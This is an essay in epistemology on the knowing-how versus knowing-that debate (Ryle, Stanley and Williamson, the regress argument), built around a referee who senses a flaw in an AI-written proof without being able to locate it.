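# Knowing How, Knowing That, and the Overseer Who Senses a Flaw in AI Reasoning

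## Knowing how, knowing that, and a reviewer who senses an error

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, commonly separates knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person who knows that Turin is in Italy has hold of a fact. A person who knows how to swim or play the piano seems to have something of another sort, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether that appearance is right. Some hold that knowing how to do a thing is knowing a fact about how to do it, in a special practical way. Others hold that it is a different kind of knowledge, which a person shows in performance. (Introductory courses usually add a third kind, acquaintance, which is how one knows one's mother or one's pets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes. It plays almost no part in this debate.)

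The dispute matters in practice for people who judge reasoning, since they can often do more than they can explain. Suppose a mathematician with twenty years of experience in her field referees a long proof written by an AI system. She reads it twice. Each line looks like it belongs in a good paper, the citations are correct, and she cannot find a step that fails, but she becomes convinced that the argument does not work. She writes to the editor that the proof fails and admits that she cannot say where. Three weeks later, a colleague notices that a lemma in the seventh section uses a bound outside the range where it holds, which invalidates the proof. Did the reviewer know that something was wrong when she wrote to the editor?

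The example is invented, but it resembles real cases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, explains that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Most model-written mathematics also comes without a formal version that a computer could check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The paper also describes a manuscript in which an AI model repaired its own faulty proof and three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the argument again.

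Mathematicians also report something like the reviewer's conviction. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), arguments written by people tend to have a "smell" that experienced readers use, perhaps subconsciously, to form a first impression of how convincing an argument is, well before they have checked its steps. Whether this sense, trained on human proofs, also works on machine-written ones is an empirical question. Referees may have to rely on it anyway. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) warn that human attention is too scarce to sort so much material.

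### Know-how, verdict and diagnosis

The question about the reviewer is hard to answer as it stands, because it runs together three things she might have.

The reviewer's know-how is her ability to spot flawed proofs, which she had before this one arrived and brings to every paper. Her verdict is that something is wrong with this particular proof. A diagnosis would also identify which step fails and why, and she doesn't have one when she writes to the editor.

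There are other ways to have one of these without the others. An expert who never reads the proof has the know-how to review it but hasn't reached a verdict. A student who flips a coin and announces that the proof is broken may well be correct, but the verdict isn't based on know-how. A referee can also be right that the proof is broken but wrong about where, blaming a sound lemma on page 12 when the error is on page 40.

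The reviewer claims that the argument, as written, does not establish its conclusion. The theorem may still be true. The main conclusions of the eleven OpenAI preprints survived revision, so a referee would have been right to reject the original proofs but wrong to reject the theorems. The flaw she claims to see is also more serious than a misprint. A harmless typo and a fatal error can each involve only a couple of symbols, and the *K2-Horizon* report notes that language models tend to confuse the two.

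Philosophers on both sides of the dispute have described people in roughly her position. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, describe a wine-taster who knows, through his skill at tasting, that the wine in front of him is a Bordeaux. The skill is a standing state that gives him new knowledge about each glass he tastes. In the reviewer's case, the skill corresponds to her know-how, and the judgement about the glass corresponds to her verdict. Stanley and Williamson take it for granted that the taster *knows*. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, describes a closer case, in which a man trying to argue himself into a course of action has a correct "hunch" that his arguments are invalid, though he can detect no fallacy in them. "Hunch" is a more cautious word than "knows", and Ryle does not say whether the hunch amounts to knowledge.

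The reviewer is an overseer, a person whose task is to judge an AI system's reasoning and to accept it, question it or stop it. Other overseers, reading a plan or a piece of code, can also judge that something is wrong without being able to say what. What they may do on the basis of that judgment depends at least partly on whether it counts as knowledge.

### What it takes to know that something is wrong

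Knowing-that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge of a fact. "She knows that the proof contains an error" reports knowledge of this sort. The traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, gives three conditions. A person S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The reviewer meets the first condition because the proof was already broken when she wrote to the editor, just as a tossed coin has already landed heads or tails before anyone looks at it. Everyone else learned that she was right from her colleague's discovery three weeks later, but that discovery cannot add to what she had at the time.

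Belief, in this analysis, means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. A referee who puts the chance of an error at 80 percent and keeps reading does not yet believe there is one. The reviewer in the example is convinced, so she meets the belief condition. Many real referees would be less sure, and an old puzzle of Colin Radford's applies to them. In it, Albert correctly answers a quiz question about when Queen Elizabeth died (1603) but thinks he is guessing. He once learned the date and never lost it, and he gets most of the other questions right as well. Radford concluded that Albert knows the answer without believing it. Critics reply either that he tacitly believes it or that he does not know it.

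The difficult question is whether the reviewer's belief is justified. Justification is traditionally required for knowledge in order to rule out lucky guesses. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. On one common version of internalism, justification depends only on what the believer can find by introspection, and the reviewer finds little besides the conviction itself. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it came from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. On their view, she could be justified without being able to give any reason, provided that her sense for bad proofs is reliable.

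Even justified true belief may not be enough for knowledge. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers on a hot day who mistake a mirage for water, but happen to find water under a rock when they reach the spot. They believed that there was water, they had reason to, and they were right, yet it seems wrong to say that they knew. Such examples are now called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper made them famous. Suppose, similarly, that a referee senses an error in a paper only because it uses a notation she associates with careless authors. This association has been reliable for years, but in this paper the notation is harmless, and the real error is somewhere else and had no influence on her. Her verdict is true and perhaps justified, but it seems to be right by luck.

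Epistemologists have proposed many repairs to the three conditions, and none has won wide acceptance. They agree much more on the need to exclude luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* cites Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain, who wrote in quite different decades but all treated a luckily true belief as less than knowledge. A rough formula is enough for the reviewer's case. To know that the proof is flawed, she must believe that it is, and she must be right by more than luck.

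### What know-how is, and two views of it

Know-how is whatever a person has when they know how to do something. This definition is deliberately minimal because the two sides disagree about what such a person has.

Both sides appeal to dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. The stock example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even while it sits untouched on a shelf. Most philosophers would say that it also keeps the disposition when it is wrapped in packing material that would stop a blow from breaking it. Skills seem to work similarly. The reviewer keeps hers while she sleeps, and during a week of flu when she would miss errors she normally catches. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called a skill "a disposition,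 or complex of dispositions". Stanley and Williamson disagree with him about nearly everything else here, but they also call skills dispositions, specifically dispositions to acquire knowledge. Calling the reviewer's skill a disposition therefore doesn't take a side.

A reviewer who knows how to spot flawed proofs becomes suspicious of bad ones and, just as importantly, stays calm in front of good ones. Distrusting every machine-written proof takes no skill, and a reader who did so would have distrusted all eleven of the OpenAI preprints. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) looked at 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no surviving confirmed error of substance in a principal result, although the assessments differ in depth and some dependencies have been only partially checked. On that record,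 blanket distrust would have condemned a good deal of sound mathematics.

The reviewer also cannot, at least on this occasion, state the cues or rules on which her skill relies. This is not unusual. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle gives the example of a wit who can make good jokes and detect bad ones but cannot give a recipe for either. He adds that people knew how to detect fallacies before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning.

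Intellectualism is the view that know-how is a kind of knowing-that. In the version that Pavese summarises in *Skill in Epistemology II*, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way you could swim yourself. You must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", a special, action-related way of thinking of the method. Anti-intellectualists, or Ryleans, deny that know-how is a kind of knowing-that.

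Ryle brought the distinction to prominence in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in London on 5 November 1945, where he complained that philosophers either ignored the discovery of ways of doing things or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts. His 1949 book brought his attack on what he called the "intellectualist legend" to a much wider readership. Anti-intellectualism then became the received view for decades, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even psychologists and neuroscientists appealed to Ryle's distinction when discussing their findings. Objections appeared in the journals, but a reviewer of Stanley's later book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that most philosophers seem to have given the matter little thought, and that many may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. In 2001 Jason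 Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the debate with an article defending intellectualism. The renewed debate has produced new versions of both views and some complaints about how its participants read Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent work ignores most of what he argued.

### Two tempting arguments about the reviewer

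With the two views in hand, it can look as if the reviewer's case settles itself. An intellectualist might reason as follows.

1. The reviewer knows how to spot flawed proofs.
2. Know-how is knowledge of facts.
3. She reached her verdict on this proof by using that know-how.
4. So she knows that something is wrong with this proof.

Ordinary speech supports the argument. English uses the same verb for both kinds of knowledge, and if someone knows how to spot bad proofs and has just spotted one, it sounds odd to say she doesn't know it is bad. We also don't ask the wine-taster for a chemical analysis before accepting that he knows a Bordeaux when he tastes it.

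A follower of Ryle might be drawn to the mirror image.

1. The reviewer reached her verdict on this proof by using her skill at spotting flawed proofs, and had nothing else to go on.
2. That skill is not knowledge of facts.
3. So she does not know that anything is wrong with this proof.

Ryle counted mathematics among the disciplines whose experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it by working well. A referee who has no error to point to may seem to be in exactly that position, because she has shown a fine sensitivity to bad arguments but has no fact to report. Her letter to the editor would then express what Ryle called a hunch, and it would still be only a hunch if it turned out to be correct.

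Meanwhile, the editor has to decide what to do with the letter. If the first argument is sound, the reviewer knows that the proof fails, and sending it back looks reasonable even without a diagnosis. If the second is sound, the editor has a feeling to go on, from a reviewer whose feelings may have a good record. Both arguments need testing. They differ on whether know-how is knowledge of facts, so we begin with the reasons for thinking that it is.

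## The case that knowing how is knowing a fact

The best-known argument for intellectualism began as a footnote. In 1998 Jason Stanley was writing a paper on what it is to know the meaning of a word. Michael Devitt, another philosopher of language, had argued that such knowledge is know-how rather than knowledge of facts. Stanley replied in a footnote that every existing linguistic theory of phrases like "how to swim" implies that know-how is knowledge of facts. He sent the draft to Timothy Williamson, who had held a similar view for several years, and they began an article together. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) concluded that know-how is a kind of knowing-that. Stanley (2011) developed the argument at book length in *Know How*.

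### From questions to facts

Consider some things people might say at the journal that received the AI-written proof.

- The editor knows who refereed the paper.
- The editor knows where the old reports are.
- The editor knows whom to ask about number theory.
- The reviewer knows how to spot a flawed proof.

In the first three sentences, the words after "knows" form what linguists call an embedded question. Someone who knows who refereed the paper knows the answer to the question "Who refereed the paper?", and that answer is a fact, for example that Dr Lindqvist refereed it. Stanley and Williamson see no reason to treat the last sentence differently.

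1. In "S knows how to do X", the phrase "how to do X" is an embedded question, like the phrases that follow "knows" in "knows who" and "knows where" sentences.
2. When "knows" takes an embedded question, the sentence is true just in case the person knows a proposition that answers the question.
3. So "S knows how to do X" is true just in case S knows a proposition that answers the question "how to do X".

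The second premise is the standard view in linguistics, and linguists did not adopt it to refute Ryle. This gives the argument much of its force, because a Rylean who agrees that "knows who" and "knows where" report knowledge of facts has to explain why "knows how" is an exception.

Some critics answer that "how to swim" is not a question but what linguists call a free relative. In "I ate what she cooked", the free relative "what she cooked" stands for some food. "How to swim" would likewise stand for a way of swimming, and a person who knows how to swim would be familiar with that way much as she might be familiar with Paris. The proposal has some appeal because familiarity, like know-how, comes in degrees. But "how to swim" fails the usual tests for free relatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. We can say that someone has always known how to swim and has never wondered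 how, and people wonder about questions. We can ask "Mark knows how to do *what*?", although a free relative can't contain a second question word. And "believe" can be followed by a free relative but not by "how to swim".

Other critics challenge the second premise. If Jenny discovers an interesting question, and the question is who left yesterday, it doesn't follow that she has discovered who left yesterday, which is odd if the phrase "who left yesterday" simply stands for the question. Stanley replies that "discover" and "know" each cover two relations, one to a thing and one to the answer to a question. German has separate verbs for the two kinds of knowing, *kennen* for the first and *wissen* for the second, and intellectualism concerns only *wissen*.

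### Which question, and how many answers

The conclusion of the argument is still rather loose, because "how to spot a flawed proof" could be any of several questions. The infinitive "to spot" has no spoken subject, and it hides a word like "could" or "ought". Stanley and Williamson therefore find four readings. "The reviewer knows how to spot a flawed proof" might mean that she knows

- how she ought to spot one,
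- how people in general ought to spot one,
- how she herself could spot one, or
- how people in general could spot one.

They identify know-how with knowing how she herself could do it.

The choice between "could" and "ought" depends a good deal on the question word. If John knows whom to call in an emergency, he knows whom he ought to call, but if he knows where to buy an Italian newspaper, he knows where he could buy one. "How" usually goes with "could", but knowing how to behave at a party is knowing how one ought to behave.

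Following the linguist Angelika Kratzer, Stanley holds that a person "could" do something if she does it in at least one of a range of possible situations, and that the context of the conversation sets the range. A trainer who has just watched a man bench-press 200 pounds may tell him "You can lift 200 pounds", meaning with his body as it is today. The trainer may say the same thing just as truly to a big man who hasn't exercised for years, meaning after some months of training.

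The words "she herself" also matter. Stanley and Williamson imagine John looking through what he takes to be a window at a man whose trousers are on fire. He is actually looking into a mirror. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that *his own* are, so he has no reason to reach for water. In the same way, the reviewer has to know that a way of reading proofs is one that she could use, thinking of herself as herself. (Stanley and Williamson add the requirement of a practical mode of presentation because a non-cyclist who watches someone ride and hears "you could ride that way too" doesn't thereby know how to ride.)

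She needs to know only one such way. Stanley credits Will Starr with the example "John knows which Beatles albums are good and where to find them." To know which albums are good, John has to know of every good one that it is good. To know where to find them, he needs to know of only one shop that stocks them. The sentence uses "knows" only once, so the difference must come from the questions. "How to" questions behave like the one about where to find the albums, so a cook who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

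Putting these points together gives the intellectualist's truth condition:

> S knows how to do X if and only if, for some way w of doing X, S knows that w is a way for S to do X.

"A way for S to do X" is short for a way in which S herself could do X.

The position of "for some way w" is important. Stanley writes the condition in the notation of formal semantics, in which a question is a function that takes a possible world and returns a proposition. For a person x and a task F, the question "how to F" is

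> λj λi ∃m [x can F by way m in world j, and x can F by way m in world i].

If we put in the actual world for j, we get a proposition that is true in a world i if and only if at least one way in which x can actually F is also a way in which x can F in i. To know how to F is to know that proposition. Josh Dever raised a difficulty with the example of a man who stands in front of two shops and knows that one of them sells Italian newspapers, but not which. The man knows that *there is* a place in front of him where he could buy one, but he doesn't know where to buy one. Stanley responds by counting only places where the man already knows he could buy one. The plain formula gets the same result by putting "for some way w" outside "S knows that", though Stanley admits that this order is difficult to derive from the grammar of the sentence. This leaves a small gap between the linguistic argument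 and the truth condition it is supposed to support.

Context can also loosen or tighten the condition. Someone may say "I know how to open this door" after hearing only that it involves a credit card somehow, and add that they will figure out the rest. Katherine Hawley observes that in Britain a person who "knows how to drive" can normally drive a car with a manual gearbox, but in most American conversations the phrase doesn't imply this. Adults say a child knows how to cook if she can use the stove safely, but they expect much more of a trainee chef. Stanley explains these shifts by the range of ways of doing something that the speakers have in mind, and he finds the same shifts with "knows where".

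### What the reviewer would know

On this account, the sentence "The reviewer knows how to spot a flawed proof" is true if and only if there is some way w of spotting flawed proofs such that she knows this fact:

> w is a way in which I myself could spot a flawed proof.

Here, w is however she goes about it, which might include reading the main lemmas against examples she remembers and slowing down wherever a hard step looks too easy. She need not be able to describe any of this. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, notes that on Stanley and Williamson's view the fact can contain a "this" that refers to the method, so the reviewer could express the fact by saying "This is a way I can do it" while doing it.

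The way only has to lead her to a verdict. Having a way to reach a diagnosis as well would be a separate fact about her, so she can fail to find the bad lemma and still know how to spot flawed proofs.

The fact concerns the reviewer and her way of reading, and she would still have known it if the AI-written proof had been sound. So even if intellectualism is true, the fact that makes up her know-how is different from the fact that this proof is flawed. This is a problem for the quick argument from "know-how is knowledge of facts" to "she knows that something is wrong with this proof".

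### Languages without a "how"

Ian Rumfitt objected in 2003 that the argument relies on English grammar, and that other languages express knowing how differently. A French speaker says *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", and an Italian says *Maria sa nuotare*. Neither sentence has a question word. Stanley replies that they contain one that speakers understand but do not pronounce.

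That reply is harder to give for Russian. Russian speakers ascribe skills with the verb *umet'*, which takes an infinitive and never a question or a that-clause, so it leaves no place for a hidden "how". Russian also has the construction with a question word, and a speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how (*znaet kak*) to play the piano but lacks the skill to play it (*umet'*). Critics conclude that these are two different states and that English uses "knows how" for both. They see signs of the difference in English too, since "she learnt to swim" seems to imply that she can swim, while "she learnt how to swim" may not.

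According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, intellectualists answer that the two halves of the Russian sentence differ in whose action they describe. John knows how *one* plays the piano, perhaps from reading about it, but not how *he himself* could play it. The sentence would be contradictory if the first half meant that he knows how he himself could play. On this explanation, the Russian question construction has the same two readings as the English one, and its "he himself" reading matches *umet'*.

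Intellectualists can also argue from translation. If an *umet'* sentence translates correctly as "S knows how to do X", and translation preserves truth conditions, then the Russian sentence, whatever its grammar, is true if and only if S knows an answer to the question of how he himself could do X.

The point about whose action is meant answers the example of John and the piano. The argument from translation is weaker, because it assumes the intellectualist reading of the English sentence. A critic who thinks that English "knows how" is ambiguous will say that *umet'* translates only the sense that does not report knowledge of a fact. Neither reply explains why Russian has a verb for skills that never takes a question. I think the linguistic evidence still favours intellectualism in English, but less strongly than the English sentences alone suggest.

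Some philosophers, including Devitt and Alva Noë, object to this approach and ask why the way people talk should reveal what kind of state know-how is. A comparison with belief partly answers them. We say that people believe *that* something is so, and treating beliefs as attitudes to propositions also helps explain what people do. Grammar and the explanation of behaviour support each other for belief, so intellectualists want a second argument, based on what people do with their know-how.

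### The argument from intentional action

That argument starts from the premise that people know how to do the things they do on purpose. Ryle, Stanley, Williamson and nearly everyone else in the debate accept this.

1. If S intentionally does X, then S knows how to do X.
2. If S intentionally does X, then there are some means such that S knows that they are means for her to do X.
3. So anyone who intentionally does X both knows how to do X and knows a fact about the means of doing it.
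4. The best explanation of this is that knowing how to do X consists, at least in part, in knowing such a fact.

An example from Hawley shows how closely know-how is connected to intention. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She therefore succeeds whenever she tries to annoy him. Still, she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him, and a natural explanation is that she can't annoy him intentionally in the way she actually does.

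The second premise needs more defence. Many theories of action hold that doing something intentionally involves a plan, which Alvin Goldman described as a belief about the means to one's end. But the premise requires knowledge, not just belief. John Gibbons used cases of luck to argue that knowledge is needed. Someone who wins a fair lottery has not won intentionally, and someone who cuts a wire at random and happens to defuse a bomb has not defused it intentionally. Both people seem to lack knowledge of how to bring the result about.

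Kieran Setiya objects that some actions are too simple to need even a belief about means. Suppose a man's hand was paralysed in an accident and has since healed, but he doesn't believe that it has. He intends to clench his fist anyway, and it closes. He clenched it intentionally without believing that he would succeed. Pavese replies that he may still have given success a fairly high probability, and that high enough confidence can amount to knowledge. This reply works for a hopeful patient, but it is less convincing for one who tries only because the doctor insists and who expects nothing to happen.

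Setiya has also used the example of clenching a fist to attack the idea that know-how is knowledge of what one can do. In this version the man believes, correctly but irrationally, that he has recovered from his paralysis. Setiya says that the man knows how to clench his fist but, because his belief is unjustified, does not know that he is able to. Stanley accepts that the man doesn't know he can clench his fist as things now stand, but replies that he knows of a way in which he could clench it in situations where he is not paralysed, and that this is all know-how requires.

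Even if both premises are true, the step to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, and a Rylean can offer another explanation. Perhaps acting on purpose takes both a skill and some knowledge of means, just as driving to Turin takes both a working car and some idea of the route. The two would then always occur together in intentional action without being the same thing. The words "at least in part" also allow know-how to include something besides knowledge of a fact.

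The argument doesn't fit the reviewer's case perfectly. She reads the proof intentionally, to find out whether it works, so the argument gives some reason to think she knows facts about how to test a proof. But she did not decide to become convinced that the proof fails. The conviction came while she was reading, much as one suddenly recognises a face, and a premise about intentional action doesn't obviously apply to it.

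### Does know-how require ability?

Stanley's answer to Setiya relies on the idea that someone can know how to do a thing without currently being able to do it. Early intellectualists went further and denied that know-how requires ability at all. If Ryle was right that know-how is a kind of ability, a person who loses the ability should lose the know-how too, whereas a person can easily still know a fact after losing the ability to act on it.

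Carl Ginet made the case in 1975 with everyday examples. He could lift a hundred pounds off the floor and his eight-year-old son could not, but it would be odd to explain this by a difference in know-how, because the boy just wasn't strong enough. An expert skier who gets stomach cramps halfway down a slope skis the rest badly but still knows how to ski well. Stanley and Williamson added a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. She can no longer play, but it sounds wrong to say that she no longer knows how. They also gave an example from Jeff King, of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt that she can't perform herself.

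John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright (2009) tested the instructor example on 190 people. In their story, Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years. He is in great demand, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Barker reports that 81 percent of the participants judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

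The result shows that most people will say someone "knows how" to do a thing he is unable to do, but not which of the four readings they have in mind. Pat obviously knows how *one* does the stunts, and that may be all the participants were agreeing to. They may also have been giving him credit for knowing how to *teach* the stunts, which is a different skill. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask whether Pat knows how he himself could do them.

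Barker argues that, by Stanley and Williamson's own formula, Pat doesn't have know-how without ability. To know how to do the stunts in their sense, he must know of some way that it is a way for *him* to do them. Suppose severe arthritis stops him. Then either there is no such way, and he lacks the know-how, or the way is one in which he could do them if he didn't have arthritis. In the second case, Barker says, he has the ability and merely can't exercise it, like a pastry chef who is able to make laminated dough but has run out of butter.

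Bengson and Moffett had expected this sort of objection. They compared Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of the stunts and knows which muscles a skier must contract and when. They said that Pat knows how to do the stunts, because Pat is in a state that could guide somebody's successful performance, while Albert knows only how one does them. Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could guide somebody too, since a skier could think "contract this muscle now" on the way down. If that is enough for know-how, then Albert knows how to do ski stunts, which Bengson and Moffett wanted to deny.

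Barker treats the pianist in the same way. If she still knows how to play, she knows a way she could play if she had hands. But if her hands were restored she could play again at once, so she must have kept the general ability and lost only the opportunity to use it. Either way, she is not a counterexample to the weaker claim that know-how requires having had the ability at some time. In the last case, a mathematician named Louis knows a procedure for finding any digit of π but could never live long enough to reach the 10^46th. Barker says that Louis has the relevant ability because he can begin the calculation, even though he will never finish it.

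The argument is persuasive about Pat but less so about the others. Being able to start a calculation is different from being able to find the digit, and most people would say that a pianist without arms has lost the ability to play. Barker can call what she has kept a general ability, and Stanley can call it knowledge of how she could play in normal circumstances, but they agree on nearly all the facts about her, so part of this dispute is about how to use the word "ability".

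Some intellectualists, including Pavese, now accept that know-how requires ability, and Barker thinks that all parties should. Intellectualists can accept this consistently, because the truth condition requires S to know that w is a way she could do X, and that can't be true unless she could, in some sense, do X. The two sides then disagree about whether ability is *enough* for know-how. Susie's talent for annoying Joe shows that not every ability is enough. A Rylean has to say what know-how requires beyond reliable success, and show that this further requirement is not knowledge of a fact.

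Unlike Pat, who can explain to his students stunts he can't do, the reviewer can detect a flawed proof but would struggle to teach anyone else to do it. If know-how requires ability, she easily meets the requirement. But her case is harder for the intellectualist in another way, because little apart from her success suggests that she knows the fact she is supposed to know.

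## Ryle's case that skill is not knowledge of facts

Ryle's 1945 address describes two chess players, one clever and one stupid. The clever player tells the other every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them, but he may still play badly. Ryle concludes that no set of truths anyone could have told him would have made him a good player.

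The same thing could happen at the journal. Suppose the reviewer writes out her best advice for a new referee: check that the author uses each bound only where it holds, be wary when a hard step takes one line, and try the main lemma on a small example. The referee learns the list by heart and reads the AI-written proof. He knows that nobody should use a bound outside its range, but he doesn't notice that the bad lemma in the seventh section does this, and he recommends acceptance.

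An intellectualist might reply that the stupid player has only learnt to recite the maxims and doesn't really know them, and that he would make the right move if he thought seriously about the right maxim at the right point in the game. Ryle answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim then. Even if he thought of it by luck, he might not see that it fitted the position, or how to follow it. If someone told him which positions it fits, he would still have to apply that truth as well.

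People can also have the skill without the maxims. Ryle says a girl may be a clever cook without ever having considered a general truth about cooking. Some philosophers would say she knows such truths "implicitly". Ryle calls this a "shuffle", because it assumes that know-how is knowledge of facts and doesn't explain why someone who knows the same truths explicitly can still be a foolish cook.

The chess player is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that know-how is knowledge of facts that one could list, but less so for Stanley and Williamson. They can say that the good player knows some fact in a practical way, and that nobody can pass on this way of knowing it by reciting maxims. To answer them, a Rylean must show that knowing further facts, in whatever way, would not be enough for skill, and the regress argument is supposed to do this.

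### The regress

Ryle's "crucial objection" in *The Concept of Mind* is that people can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, just as they can play chess intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act had to begin with intelligently considering a proposition, nobody could ever begin. In the 1945 address he compares this to a world where everyone must borrow money and nobody has any to lend.

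Philosophers disagree about how to set the argument out. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes to this:

1. If S does X, S uses her know-how for doing X.
2. S's know-how for doing X is her knowledge of some fact p.
3. To use her knowledge of p, S must contemplate the proposition that p.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something that S does.

Suppose the reviewer tests a lemma. By 1 and 2, she uses her knowledge of some fact about testing lemmas. By 3, she must contemplate that fact. By 4 and 1, she must use her know-how for contemplating it, which by 2 is knowledge of a second fact. By 3, she must contemplate that fact too, and so on. She would have to contemplate infinitely many facts before she could test anything. People do test lemmas, so at least one premise is false. Ryleans reject premise 2, which is intellectualism.

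Intellectualists usually reject premise 3. Carl Ginet gave the standard counterexample in 1975. When he leaves a room, he turns the knob and pushes the door, using his knowledge that this will open it, but he does so automatically, without formulating that proposition or any other. If people can use their knowledge of facts without contemplating it, the regress does not start.

Stanley and Williamson also object to premise 1 and restrict it to intentional actions, because people don't use know-how to digest food, for example. The regress then fails even if we always contemplate the facts we use, because the contemplation need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light doesn't set out to contemplate the proposition that the light is red. Alva Noë suggested that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear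 why we should think this happens every time.

Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Explanation to Intellectual Action and Regress Argument*, object that Ryle never held premise 1 in the form that Stanley and Williamson attack. His premise was about *intelligent* actions, and he contrasted a clumsy man, who trips by accident, with a clown, who trips on purpose and with skill. Chen and Zhou are right about what Ryle wrote, but their correction saves the regress argument only if an action can be intelligent without being intentional.

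Another version of the regress avoids contemplation altogether. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the others with a single premise:

> Whenever S uses her knowledge of p, she also uses her know-how for using it, which is a different state from her knowledge of p.

By premise 2, this further know-how is knowledge of another fact, q. To use her knowledge of q, she needs still more know-how, and so on. Ginet's door example doesn't answer this version, because he might use such know-how without thinking about anything. The stupid chess player also seems to support the new premise, since he knows the maxims but lacks whatever it takes to use them.

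Intellectualists reply that people don't need a separate skill to use their knowledge of facts, because part of knowing that the light is red is being ready to brake. Stanley adds that if using knowledge of facts takes know-how, then using know-how should take still more know-how, so Ryle has a regress of his own. Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, answers that know-how is an ability, and that people exercise abilities directly, without having to apply them first. But Ginet seems to use his knowledge about the door just as directly. Both sides need some kind of knowledge that people can act on without first having to apply it, and this version of the regress doesn't settle which kind that is.

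### Intelligent acts that nobody intends

By the 2010s most philosophers in the debate thought that Ginet had refuted Ryle's regress argument. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, thinks they abandoned it too soon. He disputes Stanley's claim that we bring our knowledge to bear on a situation automatically, and so can do it well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson points out that forgetting a friend's birthday is stupid even though it is automatic in this sense.

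He also describes Suzy, who is asked by a colleague whether Jill's party will be a success. Suzy knows that Jill is a good host, that Jill has invited Jack, and that parties with Jack usually go wrong. After a moment's thought she recalls that Jack has gone to Ohio, and predicts that the party will go well. Thinking of Jack was clever. It would have been stupid to stop and consider whether aliens might invade during the party, even though she would have reached the same answer. We praise Suzy because Jack came to mind, although she didn't decide to think of him.

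The regress can now start again from these premises:

1. If S does something intelligently, whether or not she intends to do it, she manifests know-how.
2. Know-how is knowledge of a fact.
3. S can manifest her knowledge of a fact intelligently or stupidly.

When Suzy thinks of Jack at the right moment, she manifests know-how. By premise 2, that know-how is knowledge of some fact, perhaps about what matters to parties. If she also manifested that knowledge intelligently, she needed more know-how to do so, and so on.

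The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that distinguishes two senses of "manifest". In one sense, an action manifests know-how if the know-how guides it, and then the regress follows. In the other, an action manifests know-how if the action is evidence of the know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age although the age doesn't guide them. A driver who checks her blind spot manifests her know-how in this second sense, and being evidence is not a further act that she performs intelligently or stupidly.

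This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how the driver came to look, which is what makes her glance evidence of her know-how. Chen and Zhou make a similar complaint and propose that someone acts intelligently only if she *could* explain her action by some proposition. Their clown passes this test because he could say that he planned to make the audience laugh. The reviewer could explain why she reread a page, but not why she is convinced that the proof fails. Either her conviction fails the test, or "I have read a lot of proofs" counts as an explanation and the test excludes very little.

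The intellectualist has a simpler reply. Premise 3 allows that some manifestations of knowledge are intelligent, but the regress is infinite only if all of them are. The chain could end in a process that isn't intelligent, like digestion. Löwenstein objects that whatever picks the right piece of knowledge out of thousands and fits it to the details of the case is a paradigm of intelligence, even when it is automatic. He points out that we often read street signs without meaning to, and that we still exercise our knowledge of how to read when we do. This example shows that an automatic step *can* be intelligent, but not that the last step always is.

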